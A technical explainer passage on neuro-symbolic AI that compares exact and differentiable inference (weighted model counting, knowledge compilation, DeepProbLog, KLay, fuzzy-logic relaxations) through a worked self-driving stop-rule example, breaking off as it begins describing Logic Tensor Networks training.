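# Differentiable and exact inference in neuro-symbolic AI: what each gives up in explanation and guarantees

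## Rules, neural networks and the two ways of joining them

Neuro-symbolic AI studies systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules to produce an output. The network learns from examples and handles raw input such as camera images, while the rules hold knowledge that people can write down, such as traffic law. Researchers combine the two because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. In *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures*, Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues (2024) list the usual complaints that neural networks need large amounts of data, offer no easy way to add expert knowledge, rarely let anyone see how they reached a prediction, and sometimes produce outputs that violate a constraint. Logical systems accept knowledge readily and their reasoning can be inspected, but they handle noise and uncertainty badly. The computation they need also tends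 to grow exponentially with the number of symbols and the length of the formulas.

A designer who wants to combine rules with a neural network must choose how the system will apply the rules. Some designers turn the rules into smooth arithmetic so that the whole system can learn by gradient descent, as ordinary networks do. Others keep the reasoning discrete or calculate its probabilities exactly. The choice affects how fast the system runs and how much computation it needs. It also affects what people can claim about a conclusion, such as that it obeys the rules or that a person can trace it back to them. The two approaches can overlap, since an exactly calculated probability can be smooth enough for the system to learn from.

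### Facts, rules and derivation

A fact is a statement that the system takes as true. A rule is a statement that a conclusion holds if certain conditions hold, and a rule base is a collection of rules. The textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* illustrates facts and rules with a small electrical installation. One fact is that the outside supply is live. Two of the rules are that wire 5 is live if the outside supply is live, and that wire 3 is live if wire 5 is live and circuit breaker 1 works. Further rules connect wire 3 to a lamp through switch 3 and wire 4.

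To derive that the lamp is lit, a program can start from the facts and look for a rule whose conditions are already established. It adds that rule's conclusion to the established statements and repeats until no rule adds anything new. Here the chain runs from the supply to wire 5, wire 3, wire 4 and the lamp. The program uses each rule at most once, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base. A record of the facts and named rules behind a conclusion is called a proof trace.

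This procedure is sound, meaning that whatever it derives is true in every situation where all the facts and rules are true. Suppose some derived statement were false in such a situation. The conditions of the rule that produced the first false statement came earlier, so they would be true. That rule would then have true conditions and a false conclusion, which contradicts the assumption that all the rules are true.

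Soundness does not guarantee that the facts are true, nor does it depend on what they are about. The program treats a name such as "live_w5" as a bare label, and only the people who chose it know what it stands for. If the labels of two wires were swapped throughout, every step of the derivation would still follow.

In the textbook's language, failing to derive a statement shows only that the facts and rules do not settle whether it is true. Feldstein and colleagues describe a stronger convention from logic programming, the closed-world assumption, under which any input fact missing from the list counts as false.

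### The driving rules

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, discuss a car that must decide from dashcam images whether to stop. Their basic rule demands a stop for any pedestrian or red light, and a variant lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the same case as an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Three rules express this behavior:

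- **R1:** stop if there is a red light and no emergency.
- **R2:** stop if there is a pedestrian and no emergency.
- **R3:** stop if there is a pedestrian and an emergency.

"Emergency" means the car itself is an emergency vehicle on call. R2 and R3 together mean "always stop for a pedestrian", but each covers different circumstances. If no rule applies, the car may go.

Red light, pedestrian and emergency are concepts, meaning named properties that a network predicts from raw input and the rules use. This network is called the concept extractor. Feldstein and colleagues call a system composite if it keeps the network and the rules as separate parts, as this one does, and monolithic if it builds the logic into the network's structure. In a composite system, one can inspect what passes between the two parts.

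Suppose that for one image the extractor reports a probability of 0.7 for a red light, 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.2 for an emergency. Treat the three as independent, so that learning the truth about one would not change the probability of another. Rounding each number at 0.5 gives plain truth values: red light true, the others false. The derivation is then brief:

1. "Red light" is a fact.
2. "Emergency" is not among the facts, so it counts as false and "no emergency" holds.
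3. Both conditions of R1 hold, so the conclusion is "stop".

R2 and R3 don't apply, because both require a pedestrian. The trace consists of the red light, the absence of an emergency, and R1. The system infers that there is no emergency because none is on the extractor's list, so the trace would be the same if the extractor had overlooked one.

### Why plain logic gives a network nothing to learn from

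A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to that sum, as the lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* describe. For a yes-or-no output, the final unit typically applies the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any score s to a number between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. Back-propagation, which the textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* presents as the standard procedure, computes the gradient for all the weights at once. It requires functions that have a derivative almost everywhere.

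Even where a derivative exists, training cannot use it if it is zero. Suppose that an image shows only a red light, but the extractor gives "red light" a score of −0.85, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.30. The concept rounds to false, no rule applies, and the car wrongly goes. Raising the score to −0.75 would improve the probability to 0.32, but the concept would still round to false, so neither the decision nor the loss would change. The gradient is therefore zero, and training leaves the weights where they are. The output changes only when the probability crosses 0.5, where it jumps and so has no derivative.

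*Differentiable Integer Linear Programming is not Differentiable* (2026) raises this objection against an earlier method for training networks on optimization problems with whole-number answers. The method passes the network's output through a step function, so a gradient computed from individual samples would be zero most of the time, "making the learning impossible". In the same analysis, adding random noise before the step and averaging the result over the noise gives a function that varies smoothly. The gradient of that average carries information, whereas the average of the individual gradients is zero. A probability is such an average over true-or-false outcomes, so probabilistic reasoning can supply gradients that a single true-or-false derivation cannot.

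The other remedy is a relaxation, which replaces a discrete logical operation with a smooth numerical function. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which multiplication replaces "and" in networks of logic gates. When each input is 0 or 1, the product agrees with ordinary logic. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.27, and a small rise in either input raises the product. The same approach covers "or". *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) describes a system that recognizes human actions from the positions of body joints and uses product formulas for both operations when it computes gradients.

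### Exact and differentiable inference

Inference here means drawing a conclusion from facts and rules. Given a set of facts and probabilities, exact inference computes what the rules entail, or how probable a conclusion is, without approximation. Differentiable inference computes a conclusion from predicted concepts in a way that gives usable gradients with respect to those predictions. One calculation can be both exact and differentiable, because being correct for its inputs doesn't prevent it from providing gradients for training.

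In R1, assuming independence, the probability of a red light and no emergency is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. This calculation is exact and also differentiable, since raising the red-light probability by 0.01 raises the result by 0.008. DeepProbLog, a programming language that connects network outputs to probabilistic logic, applies this principle to whole programs by adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which a conclusion holds (weighted model counting). Marra and colleagues list "the symbolic component must be differentiable" among the field's misconceptions. Training needs gradients for the network's weights, but a system can obtain them without differentiating through the reasoning procedure itself.

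*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives a general definition that makes the approaches easier to compare. For every possible assignment of values to the concepts, it multiplies a logical value (whether the formula holds) by a belief (how much weight the network gives the assignment), then adds up the products. Systems differ in the logical values and beliefs they use. The paper's example is the sentence "happiness requires coffee or a publication", with happiness at 1 and the other two at 0.5. One common fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, adds the two halves and makes the sentence fully true. If the halves were independent probabilities, the sentence would have a probability of 0.75. Both calculations are smooth. The fuzzy one follows its own definition, but its result is not the probability that the sentence is true.

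People also tend to confuse "exact" with "discrete". Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that this misclassifies systems in both directions, because an exact probability is a continuous number, while a network score rounded to a hard label is discrete but still a fitted guess. The driving example covers all four combinations of exact or inexact with discrete or continuous.

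| | Discrete result | Continuous result |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact, given its inputs** | "Stop", derived through R1 from the stated facts | The probability 0.56 that the conditions of R1 hold |
| **Not exact** | A network's own score for "stop", rounded to yes or no | A fuzzy degree of truth that someone reads as a probability |

Rounding also discards information before any rule is applied. The combination used in the derivation above (red light, no pedestrian, no emergency) has probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. It is the most likely of the eight combinations, but according to the extractor's probabilities it is wrong about two times in three. The derivation from it is still exact. Rocha and colleagues make the same qualification, that a logic program is exact given its clauses and a probability is exact given its factors, although their own criterion is stricter and requires a match with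 the process that generated the data. They consider this separation an advantage because an engineer can locate an error in the inputs or the rules without suspecting the reasoning step.

### Three things called a guarantee

Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, place systems on a scale of assurances. The scale runs from networks trained without stated requirements, through relaxed constraints, to networks whose architecture ensures that they meet their requirements. It measures how firmly a system meets a requirement but does not specify what the requirement is about, and writers use "guarantee" for at least three different claims.

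One guarantee is that the output obeys the rules. In the probabilistic systems that Marconato and colleagues describe, a decision that would contradict the rules, given the concepts, has probability exactly zero. This guarantee applies to the concepts that the extractor outputs, even if they are wrong. For example, if an ambulance is on call but its extractor misses the emergency, it will comply with R1 by stopping at a red light in front of an empty crossing.

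Another claim is that the system has calculated a probability correctly. The 0.56 for R1 follows from 0.7, 0.2 and the assumption that the concepts are independent. If they are dependent, the true value could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 with the same individual probabilities. If the extractor is overconfident, the 0.7 is wrong. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal either problem.

A passenger cares whether the conclusion is true of the world, meaning that the car ought to stop. That takes accurate perception and adequate rules, and R1 to R3 contain nothing about a fallen tree. As Marra and colleagues put it, a guarantee covers what the user intended only if the formal specification captures that intention and the computation respects the meaning of the symbols. The other two properties do not imply truth, and truth does not imply them, since a network with no rules can be right about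 the world on a given image.

The confusion has practical consequences. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) presents a method that turns uncertain perception into sets of possible situations for a planner, with formal guarantees on those sets, and warns that the guarantees may encourage over-trust. It recommends checking on the target domain that the perception model's probabilities match observed frequencies, auditing the constraints, and treating the method's probability setting as a risk budget, which does not guarantee that a plan will succeed.

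### Explaining the rule step and explaining the perception

"Why did the car stop?" also has two answers, because the decision has two stages. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains each stage separately, working backward from the decision. Its method first looks for a minimal set of network outputs that is enough to force the rule-based decision, then for the parts of the input that made the network produce each of those outputs. In one example, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the top number is greater. The two leading digits are enough to decide this, because a three-digit binary number that begins with 0 is at most 3 and one that begins with 1 is at least 4, so the readings of the other four digits need no explanation.

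In the car example, the rule stage picks out the red light and the absence of an emergency. Together they require "stop" whether or not a pedestrian is present, so the explanation omits the pedestrian reading. This explanation is complete as far as the rules go. Marra and colleagues call such explanations faithful to the explicit symbolic computation, but add that they do not by themselves explain how the network produced its symbols. Chiatti and colleagues find the same limitation in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover. A proof checker verifies every finished proof, but the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step. Similarly, the car's rules do not explain why the network assigned 0.7 to the red light. That value could have come from an actual traffic light or a cyclist's red jacket, and the trace through R1 would be the same.

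## Exact inference by counting the cases in which a conclusion holds

In the driving example, the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.7, a pedestrian 0.4 and an emergency 0.2. The conditions of R1 then hold with probability 0.56, those of R2 with 0.32 and those of R3 with 0.08. The probability of "stop" is less than the sum of these, 0.96, because some cases are counted twice. An image with a red light, a pedestrian and no emergency satisfies both R1 and R2.

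Counting cases instead of rules avoids the mistake. Three yes-or-no concepts can combine in eight ways. If the concepts are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its three values.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Emergency | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.056 | stop |
| yes | yes | no | 0.224 | stop |
| yes | no | yes | 0.084 | go |
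| yes | no | no | 0.336 | stop |
| no | yes | yes | 0.024 | stop |
| no | yes | no | 0.096 | stop |
| no | no | yes | 0.036 | go |
| no | no | no | 0.144 | go |

The five "stop" rows add up to 0.736. This total is the weighted model count of the formula for "stop". In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment of true and false that makes the formula true. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, define the count of a formula φ as

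WMC(φ) = Σ ∏ w(l)

The sum runs over all the models of φ, and the product runs over the statements l in each model, such as "red light" or "no emergency". The network supplies the weights w, here 0.7 for "red light" and therefore 0.3 for "no red light". If every weight were 1, the formula would give the number of models, which is five.

### The same sum as a circuit

The table doubles in length with every added concept, so thirty concepts would need more than a billion rows. Branching on one concept at a time can save much of this work. If there is an emergency (0.2), the car stops only for a pedestrian, so this branch contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If there is no emergency (0.8), the car stops for a red light or a pedestrian. The chance of at least one of them is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, so this branch contributes 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.656. The total is again 0.736.

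Written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, the calculation looks like this:

- Add (result 0.736):
  - Multiply "emergency" (0.2) by "pedestrian" (0.4), giving 0.08.
  - Multiply "no emergency" (0.8) by the following sum, giving 0.656:
    - Add (result 0.82):
      - "Red light" (0.7).
      - Multiply "no red light" (0.3) by "pedestrian" (0.4), giving 0.12.

The extractor will output different probabilities for the next image. The program substitutes them for the old ones and repeats the same few operations, without processing the rules again.

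### The gradient of an exact count

Every model contains either "red light" or "no red light", so the count splits into two parts. If there is a red light, the car stops unless there is an emergency and no pedestrian, so it stops with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. If there is no red light, the car stops only for a pedestrian, with probability 0.40. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.736.

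Neither 0.88 nor 0.40 depends on the red-light probability, so raising that probability by a small amount raises the count by 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 times as much. Maene and colleagues prove that for every formula, the derivative with respect to a concept's probability is likewise the count with the concept true minus the count with it false. For the pedestrian, the derivative is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. For the emergency, it is 0.40 − 0.82 = −0.42, which is negative because an emergency lets the car pass a red light.

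The count is therefore both exact and differentiable. Exact reasoning rules out gradient training only when it consists of a single true-or-false derivation, not in general, as is commonly believed. The extractor that scored a real red light at 0.30 received no correction when its output was rounded. With the other two concepts at 0.4 and 0.2, the exact count has a derivative of 0.48 with respect to that score, so training can raise it.

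*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) obtains this gradient without differentiating the reasoning. It starts from the correct label and computes how probable each concept is given that label. Suppose the image is labelled "stop". Cases with a red light make up 0.7 × 0.88 = 0.616 of the total of 0.736, so the probability of a red light given that label is 0.616 / 0.736 = 0.837. The method then trains the network toward 0.837 as though a person had supplied that number as the label. For a sigmoid output, the resulting gradient on the score is the target minus the prediction, 0.837 − 0.7 = 0.137. Differentiating through the count gives the same value, 0.48 / 0.736 × 0.21 = 0.137, where 0.21 is the sigmoid's slope when its output is 0.7. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two gradients always agree when the inference is exact.

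The same calculation raises the probability of a pedestrian from 0.4 to 0.54 and lowers that of an emergency from 0.2 to 0.11. If the image shows only a red light, the pedestrian probability should have fallen. The label "stop" does not specify which concept was responsible, so other images have to correct the error. Sometimes they don't, and the network is left with wrongly learned concepts.

### What rounding first would discard

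Rounding the three probabilities before applying the rules gives "stop" with certainty, although the extractor's probabilities imply a 0.264 probability that the car may go. The decision is the same with or without rounding in this example, but in other cases rounding could change it.

If the extractor gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for a red light, 0.45 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for an emergency, all three round to false, no rule applies, and the car goes. The exact count for "stop" is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.55), or about 0.67. Rounding each concept separately leaves out that at least one reason to stop is probably present, even though each is less likely than not.

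A system can be trained with the exact count and still approximate when it produces an answer. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes two decoding methods. "Greedy decoding" passes the network's most likely concepts to an ordinary solver, while "reasoning-based decoding" picks the answer with the largest total probability over all concept assignments. The paper's experiments use greedy decoding for Sudoku and reasoning-based decoding for arithmetic. Readers of a claim that a system was "trained with exact inference" should therefore also check how it produces its answers.

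### Knowledge compilation

The circuit for "stop" was easy to find by hand. Larger formulas need a program called a compiler, which rewrites a formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with certain properties. This process is known as knowledge compilation. Replacing each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition then gives the weighted model count in one pass from the inputs to the output. Most formulas do not have these properties as written, and the driving rules show what goes wrong without them.

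**Determinism** requires that no two inputs to an "or" gate can be true together. The three driving rules joined by "or" lack this property because R1 and R2 overlap, which led to the false total of 0.96. In the circuit above, one branch contains "emergency" and the other "no emergency", so no case can fall under both.

**Decomposability** requires that the inputs to an "and" gate share no concepts. The formula for "stop" can also be written as "a red light or a pedestrian, and a pedestrian or no emergency", but then both halves mention the pedestrian. Their probabilities are 0.82 and 0.88, and multiplying them gives 0.722 instead of the correct 0.736. Multiplying assumes that the halves are independent, but sharing the pedestrian makes them dependent, even though the concepts themselves are independent.

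A circuit has **smoothness** if all the inputs to each "or" gate contain the same concepts. The small circuit isn't smooth because the emergency branch leaves out the red light, and the input "red light" in the inner sum leaves out the pedestrian. The result is still correct when the weights of a concept and its opposite add up to 1, because each missing factor would equal 1. With every weight set to 1, however, the circuit would return three models instead of five. A compiler can fix this by multiplying the emergency branch by "red light or no red light" and the input "red light" by "pedestrian or no pedestrian". The two branches then return two and three models, for a total of five.

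*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) describes the standard target of compilation, a circuit form called "deterministic decomposable negation normal form". The time to calculate a probability in this form grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. A backward pass through the same circuit gives the derivatives for all the concepts at once. Training on thousands of images requires computing the count and its gradient repeatedly, so the work of compiling is spread over many uses.

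### DeepProbLog on one sum of two digits

DeepProbLog applies this method to whole logic programs. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, built it on ProbLog, a language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts. They added only the neural predicate, a statement whose probability comes from a neural network.

Their best-known test is MNIST addition, in which the program receives two images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and has to predict the sum of the digits. The training labels contain only the sum, not the individual digits. The program has two lines. The first declares that a network assigns each image a probability for each digit from 0 to 9, and the second is a rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

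Suppose that the images show a 0 and a 1, and the label is therefore 1. DeepProbLog proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the parts of the program that could matter for this answer. Two digits can add up to 1 only as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so it drops all the digits from 2 upward.
2. It runs the network on both images. In the paper's example, the first image gets 0.8 for "zero" and 0.1 for "one", and the second gets 0.2 for "zero" and 0.6 for "one". The rest of the probability belongs to the digits that no longer matter.
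3. It turns the remaining rules into a logical formula: either the first digit is 0 and the second is 1, or the first is 1 and the second is 0.
4. It compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates it. The result is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

The true label has a probability of 0.50, and training should increase it. The derivative of this probability is 0.6 for "the first digit is 0" and 0.2 for "the first digit is 1", so the gradient favors reading the first image as a zero. For the second image, the derivative is 0.8 for "one" and 0.1 for "zero". Ordinary back-propagation passes these gradients into the network. The correct reading contributes 0.48 of the 0.50, so the network already favors it in this example, and training on the label makes that reading more likely even though the label doesn't specify either digit.

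Manhaeve and colleagues compared the DeepProbLog program with a conventional image network that had to predict the sum directly. With 30,000 training pairs, the program reached 97.2% accuracy and the conventional network 93.5%. The gap widened with less data, to 92.2% against 78.3% with 3,000 pairs and 67.2% against 23.6% with 300, although DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs at the smallest size. The conventional network has to learn the sums for a hundred combinations of digits, while the network inside DeepProbLog only has to tell ten digits apart because the addition rule is given.

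A second experiment tested whether the digit network could be reused, without further training, in a program for adding two-digit numbers. The reused network reached 93.4%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained on 15,000 examples of the two-digit task. A conventional network trained on the same examples reached 60.9%.

Probabilities also let the programmer describe faults in the data. In another test, the researchers replaced some of the labels with random numbers. When 80% of the labels were replaced, the plain DeepProbLog program's accuracy fell to 46.4%. Another version added a rule that a label is random with some unknown probability. Its accuracy was 73.2%, and it estimated that probability at 0.803.

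Compilation took most of the computing time even in these small tasks. For single-digit addition, preparing and compiling one example took 0.01 seconds on average, and evaluating the network and circuit took 0.002 seconds. In the largest program, a simplified poker game, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog therefore stores and reuses its circuits. All pairs of images with the label 8 can share one circuit, since only the probabilities differ, so the single-digit task needs 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

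### Why counting is hard

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard (read "sharp P hard"). The class NP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and #P contains the corresponding problems of counting the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because knowing how many solutions there are includes knowing whether there are any. No known method can count the models of an arbitrary formula in time that grows only polynomially with the formula's length.

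Maene and colleagues show that computing the exact gradient is no easier than counting. They add a new concept t to the formula and require it to be true as well. When t is false, the new formula has no models, and when t is true, it has the same count as the original formula. The derivative with respect to t is the difference between these two counts, so it equals the original count. A fast way to compute exact gradients would therefore also be a fast way to count. They also show that approximating a derivative to within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general, which limits the guarantees possible for gradient estimators.

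Compilation does not remove this difficulty. One pass through the circuit is fast relative to its size, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula. In DeepProbLog's addition task, the circuits that Maene and colleagues prepared for KLay had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers.

These are worst cases, though, and much depends on the structure of the problem. In column-by-column addition, each column passes only a carry of 0 or 1 to the next, and a circuit can follow the same order. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* encoded addition this way in its experiments and matched the compiler's variable order to the columns, and exact circuits scaled well as the numbers grew longer. Multiplication has no such simple chain, since every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, and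 exact compilation failed on the larger instances. The amount of computation therefore depends less on the length of the numbers than on how much information must pass between parts of the problem.

### The Sudoku limit

Sudoku is an extreme case of parts that depend on one another. In the visual version, a network reads a digit from an image of each cell, and the symbolic part computes the probability that the whole board is valid. Each of the 81 cells in a 9×9 board must differ from the 20 others in its row, column or box, which makes 810 pairwise constraints. There are 9⁸¹ (roughly 2 × 10⁷⁷) ways to fill the board, and about 6.67 × 10²¹ of them are valid.

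Checking one filled board takes almost no time, and each of the 810 constraints has a tiny circuit. Combining these circuits is harder because a cell's digit affects its row, column and box, and the compiled circuit has to keep track of all of these together. The encoding adds to the difficulty because most compilers accept only true-or-false variables, so each cell needs nine of them, one for each digit. With the conditions that each cell holds exactly one digit, the encoded puzzle has 729 variables and 10,287 constraints.

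*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports which Sudoku boards exact compilers can handle. The 4×4 board, with 288 valid fillings, is easy. The kind of compiler that DeepProbLog uses cannot handle the 6×6 board, with 28,200,960 valid fillings, but another compiler, d4, can. The circuits from d4 lack a structural property that the other compiler's circuits have, and they can be combined only with probabilities that treat all the concepts as independent. No known exact compiler produces a usable circuit for the 9×9 board.

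No compiler can handle the board, even though the number of valid boards, 6.67 × 10²¹, is known exactly. Mathematicians obtained that count by analysis specific to Sudoku, and it gives every valid board the same weight. A neural network gives each board a different weight, and the weights change with every image, so the count does not help compute the probability that a particular image shows a valid board.

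An exact method can also work without a compiled circuit. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) searches through partial assignments and stops extending each one as soon as it settles the answer. In the driving example, the search might first check for a pedestrian. If there is one, the car stops whatever else is true, so the search adds 0.4 without checking anything else. If there is none, the car stops only for a red light without an emergency, which adds 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. The total is 0.736, as before.

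The search made exact inference practical on larger problems, but it still ran out of time on the largest ones. In tests by Valentin and colleagues, DeepProbLog finished training on two-digit addition but ran out of time with three or more digits. The exact search finished with four-digit numbers, taking about 6 seconds of reasoning per example, but ran out of time with eight. It could train on 4×4 Sudoku in about 45 minutes per run, but it also ran out of time on 9×9 Sudoku.

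### Faster circuits with KLay

Even when a circuit exists, evaluating it can be slow. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast when they apply the same operation to large, regular blocks of numbers. Compiled circuits are irregular, and each node connects to only a few others, so many systems evaluate them node by node on an ordinary processor.

KLay, short for "knowledge layers", groups the circuit's nodes into layers so that each layer depends only on the one before it, and merges duplicate parts. A GPU can then compute a whole layer at once by fetching values from the previous layer and adding or multiplying them in groups. The calculation remains exact, apart from rounding error.

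Maene and colleagues tested KLay on a task in which a network predicts the path with the lowest total weight across a 12×12 map from the game Warcraft. The circuit has more than a million nodes. One forward and backward pass took 11.5 seconds with node-by-node evaluation on an ordinary processor, and 18.9 seconds on a GPU. With KLay on the GPU, it took 1.6 milliseconds, less than the neural network's 2.8 milliseconds. In single-digit addition, the time for one round of training fell from 242 seconds with the original DeepProbLog to 1.3 seconds.

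These large gains remove a practical objection to circuits that fit in memory. But KLay needs a finished circuit to rearrange, so it cannot help with 9×9 Sudoku, for which there is none. Marra and colleagues likewise note that acceleration makes symbolic inference faster but does not remove the combinatorial difficulty or the computation needed to build large representations.

### Exact relative to what

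De Smet and De Raedt define neuro-symbolic inference as a sum, which exact counting computes without error. However, exact counting takes the sum's two inputs, the rules and the network's beliefs, as given, and either may be wrong.

If the programmer forgot R3, the rule about pedestrians during an emergency, the exact count for "stop" would be 0.656. The arithmetic would be correct, but no rule would require an emergency vehicle to stop for someone on the street.

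Suppose the rules are right, but the 0.7 for the red light came from a cyclist's jacket and there is no traffic light at all. With the correct value of 0, the count would have been 0.40 instead of 0.736. The derivative shows how much such an error changes the result. If the red-light probability is off by 0.1 and the other inputs stay the same, the result is off by 0.048. The derivative can therefore show which of the network's errors would matter most for a decision, but not whether the network has made one.

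The beliefs also include an assumption about how the concepts relate. Suppose that pedestrians step onto the street only when the car has a red light, while the individual probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4. The probability of a red light or a pedestrian is then 0.7 instead of 0.82. If emergencies remain independent of both, the probability of "stop" is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.64. Only the independence assumption has changed, not the rules or the three reported probabilities.

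Exact inference does not require assuming that concepts are independent. Marra and colleagues call independence a modeling choice and point out that DeepProbLog can express dependent concepts, even though its basic random choices are independent. A programmer who knew that the light and the pedestrian were connected could give the pedestrian one probability when the light is red and another when it is not. The count over all the cases would then return 0.64.

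## Relaxing logic with degrees of truth and approximate matching

A relaxation avoids the computation needed for exact counting by ignoring whether two parts of a formula mention the same concept, which causes many of the errors in relaxed logic. It gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, then calculates the value of each expression from the values of its immediate parts, working up to the whole formula. *TensorLog* (2017) calls this approach "extensional" and describes it as common in practical systems.

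The formulas come from fuzzy logic, which logicians use for vague statements that can be partly true, such as "this person is tall". Neuro-symbolic systems usually apply them to a network's probabilities instead, so the 0.4 probability of a pedestrian becomes a degree of truth of 0.4.

### Formulas for "and", "or" and "implies"

"Not a" is 1 − a in the three systems below. "And" is a t-norm, a function of two numbers for which the order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining a statement with a fully true one leaves its value unchanged. "Or" follows from the other two, because "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)".

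| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | ab | min(a, b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| a or b | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(a + b, 1) |
| a implies c, read as "not a, or c" | 1 − a + ac | max(1 − a, c) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| a implies c, derived from the t-norm | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

The last row gives the largest number b for which "a and b" is no truer than c. All the formulas agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1, but they differ from one another for values in between, where a network's outputs almost always fall.

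If a and b are the probabilities of two conditions, the product version of "and" gives the probability that both hold when the conditions are independent. The Łukasiewicz version gives the lowest probability that any dependence between them allows, and the Gödel version gives the highest. For the conditions of R1, the product is the 0.56 calculated earlier, the Łukasiewicz value is 0.5, and the Gödel value is 0.7.

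### The driving rules written in two ways

R2 and R3 together mean "stop if there is a pedestrian", so an engineer could replace them with that single rule. This would change nothing in ordinary logic, but in fuzzy logic it can change the value of "stop", as it does for the usual inputs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

| | R1, R2 and R3 | R1 and "stop if there is a pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.725 | 0.736 |
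| Gödel | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Exact count | 0.736 | 0.736 |

In product logic, R2 has a value of 0.32 and R3 a value of 0.08. They can never apply together, since one requires an emergency and the other requires its absence, so the correct total is 0.40. But the product formula for "or" subtracts an overlap of 0.32 × 0.08 and returns 0.374. The merged version matches the exact count only because R1 and "pedestrian" share no concept. Łukasiewicz logic underestimates the total further, because R2 falls to 0.2 and R3 to 0.

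The Gödel values agree here because the red light determines both. If the red light has a truth value of 0, the pedestrian 0.9 and the emergency 0.4, Gödel logic gives 0.6 for the separate rules and 0.9 for the merged one.

Such differences can change a decision. Suppose there is no red light, the pedestrian has a value of 0.55 and the emergency 0.5, and the car stops when the result is above 0.5. Product logic gives 0.474 for the three rules, so the car goes, and 0.55 for the merged rule, so the car stops. An engineer who merged the rules to tidy the rule base would therefore alter what the car does, even though the rules' logical meaning stayed the same.

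No choice of t-norm removes the problem. Suppose "pedestrian" has a value of 0.4. "Pedestrian and not pedestrian" should have a value of 0, but it gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in product logic and 0.4 in Gödel logic. Łukasiewicz logic correctly returns 0, but it also returns 0 for "pedestrian and pedestrian", which should be 0.4. Product logic returns 0.16 for the same statement. The minimum, which Gödel logic uses, is the only t-norm that leaves the value of a repeated statement unchanged, and it can give a contradiction a value above 0.

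Long derivations magnify the differences. If a conclusion needs twenty steps and each has a value of 0.95, product logic gives 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With product logic, a system that rounds at 0.5 would reject any conclusion that needs fourteen or more such steps. Gödel logic gives 0.95 however long the chain is, and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0 for the twenty steps. The product is the right probability if the steps fail independently, the Gödel value if they all fail together, and the Łukasiewicz value if no two ever fail together. A program that applies one of these formulas implicitly makes the corresponding assumption for every rule.

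### Logic Tensor Networks

Relaxed rules are mostly used to train neural networks. The best-known framework for this is Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe in full in the paper of the same name. An LTN assigns a neural network to each property or relation in the rules, and training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible.

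Suppose that a network scores "stop" directly from the image, alongside its score for "pedestrian", and that the engineers want it to respect the rule "in every image, pedestrian implies stop". LTN training proceeds as follows:

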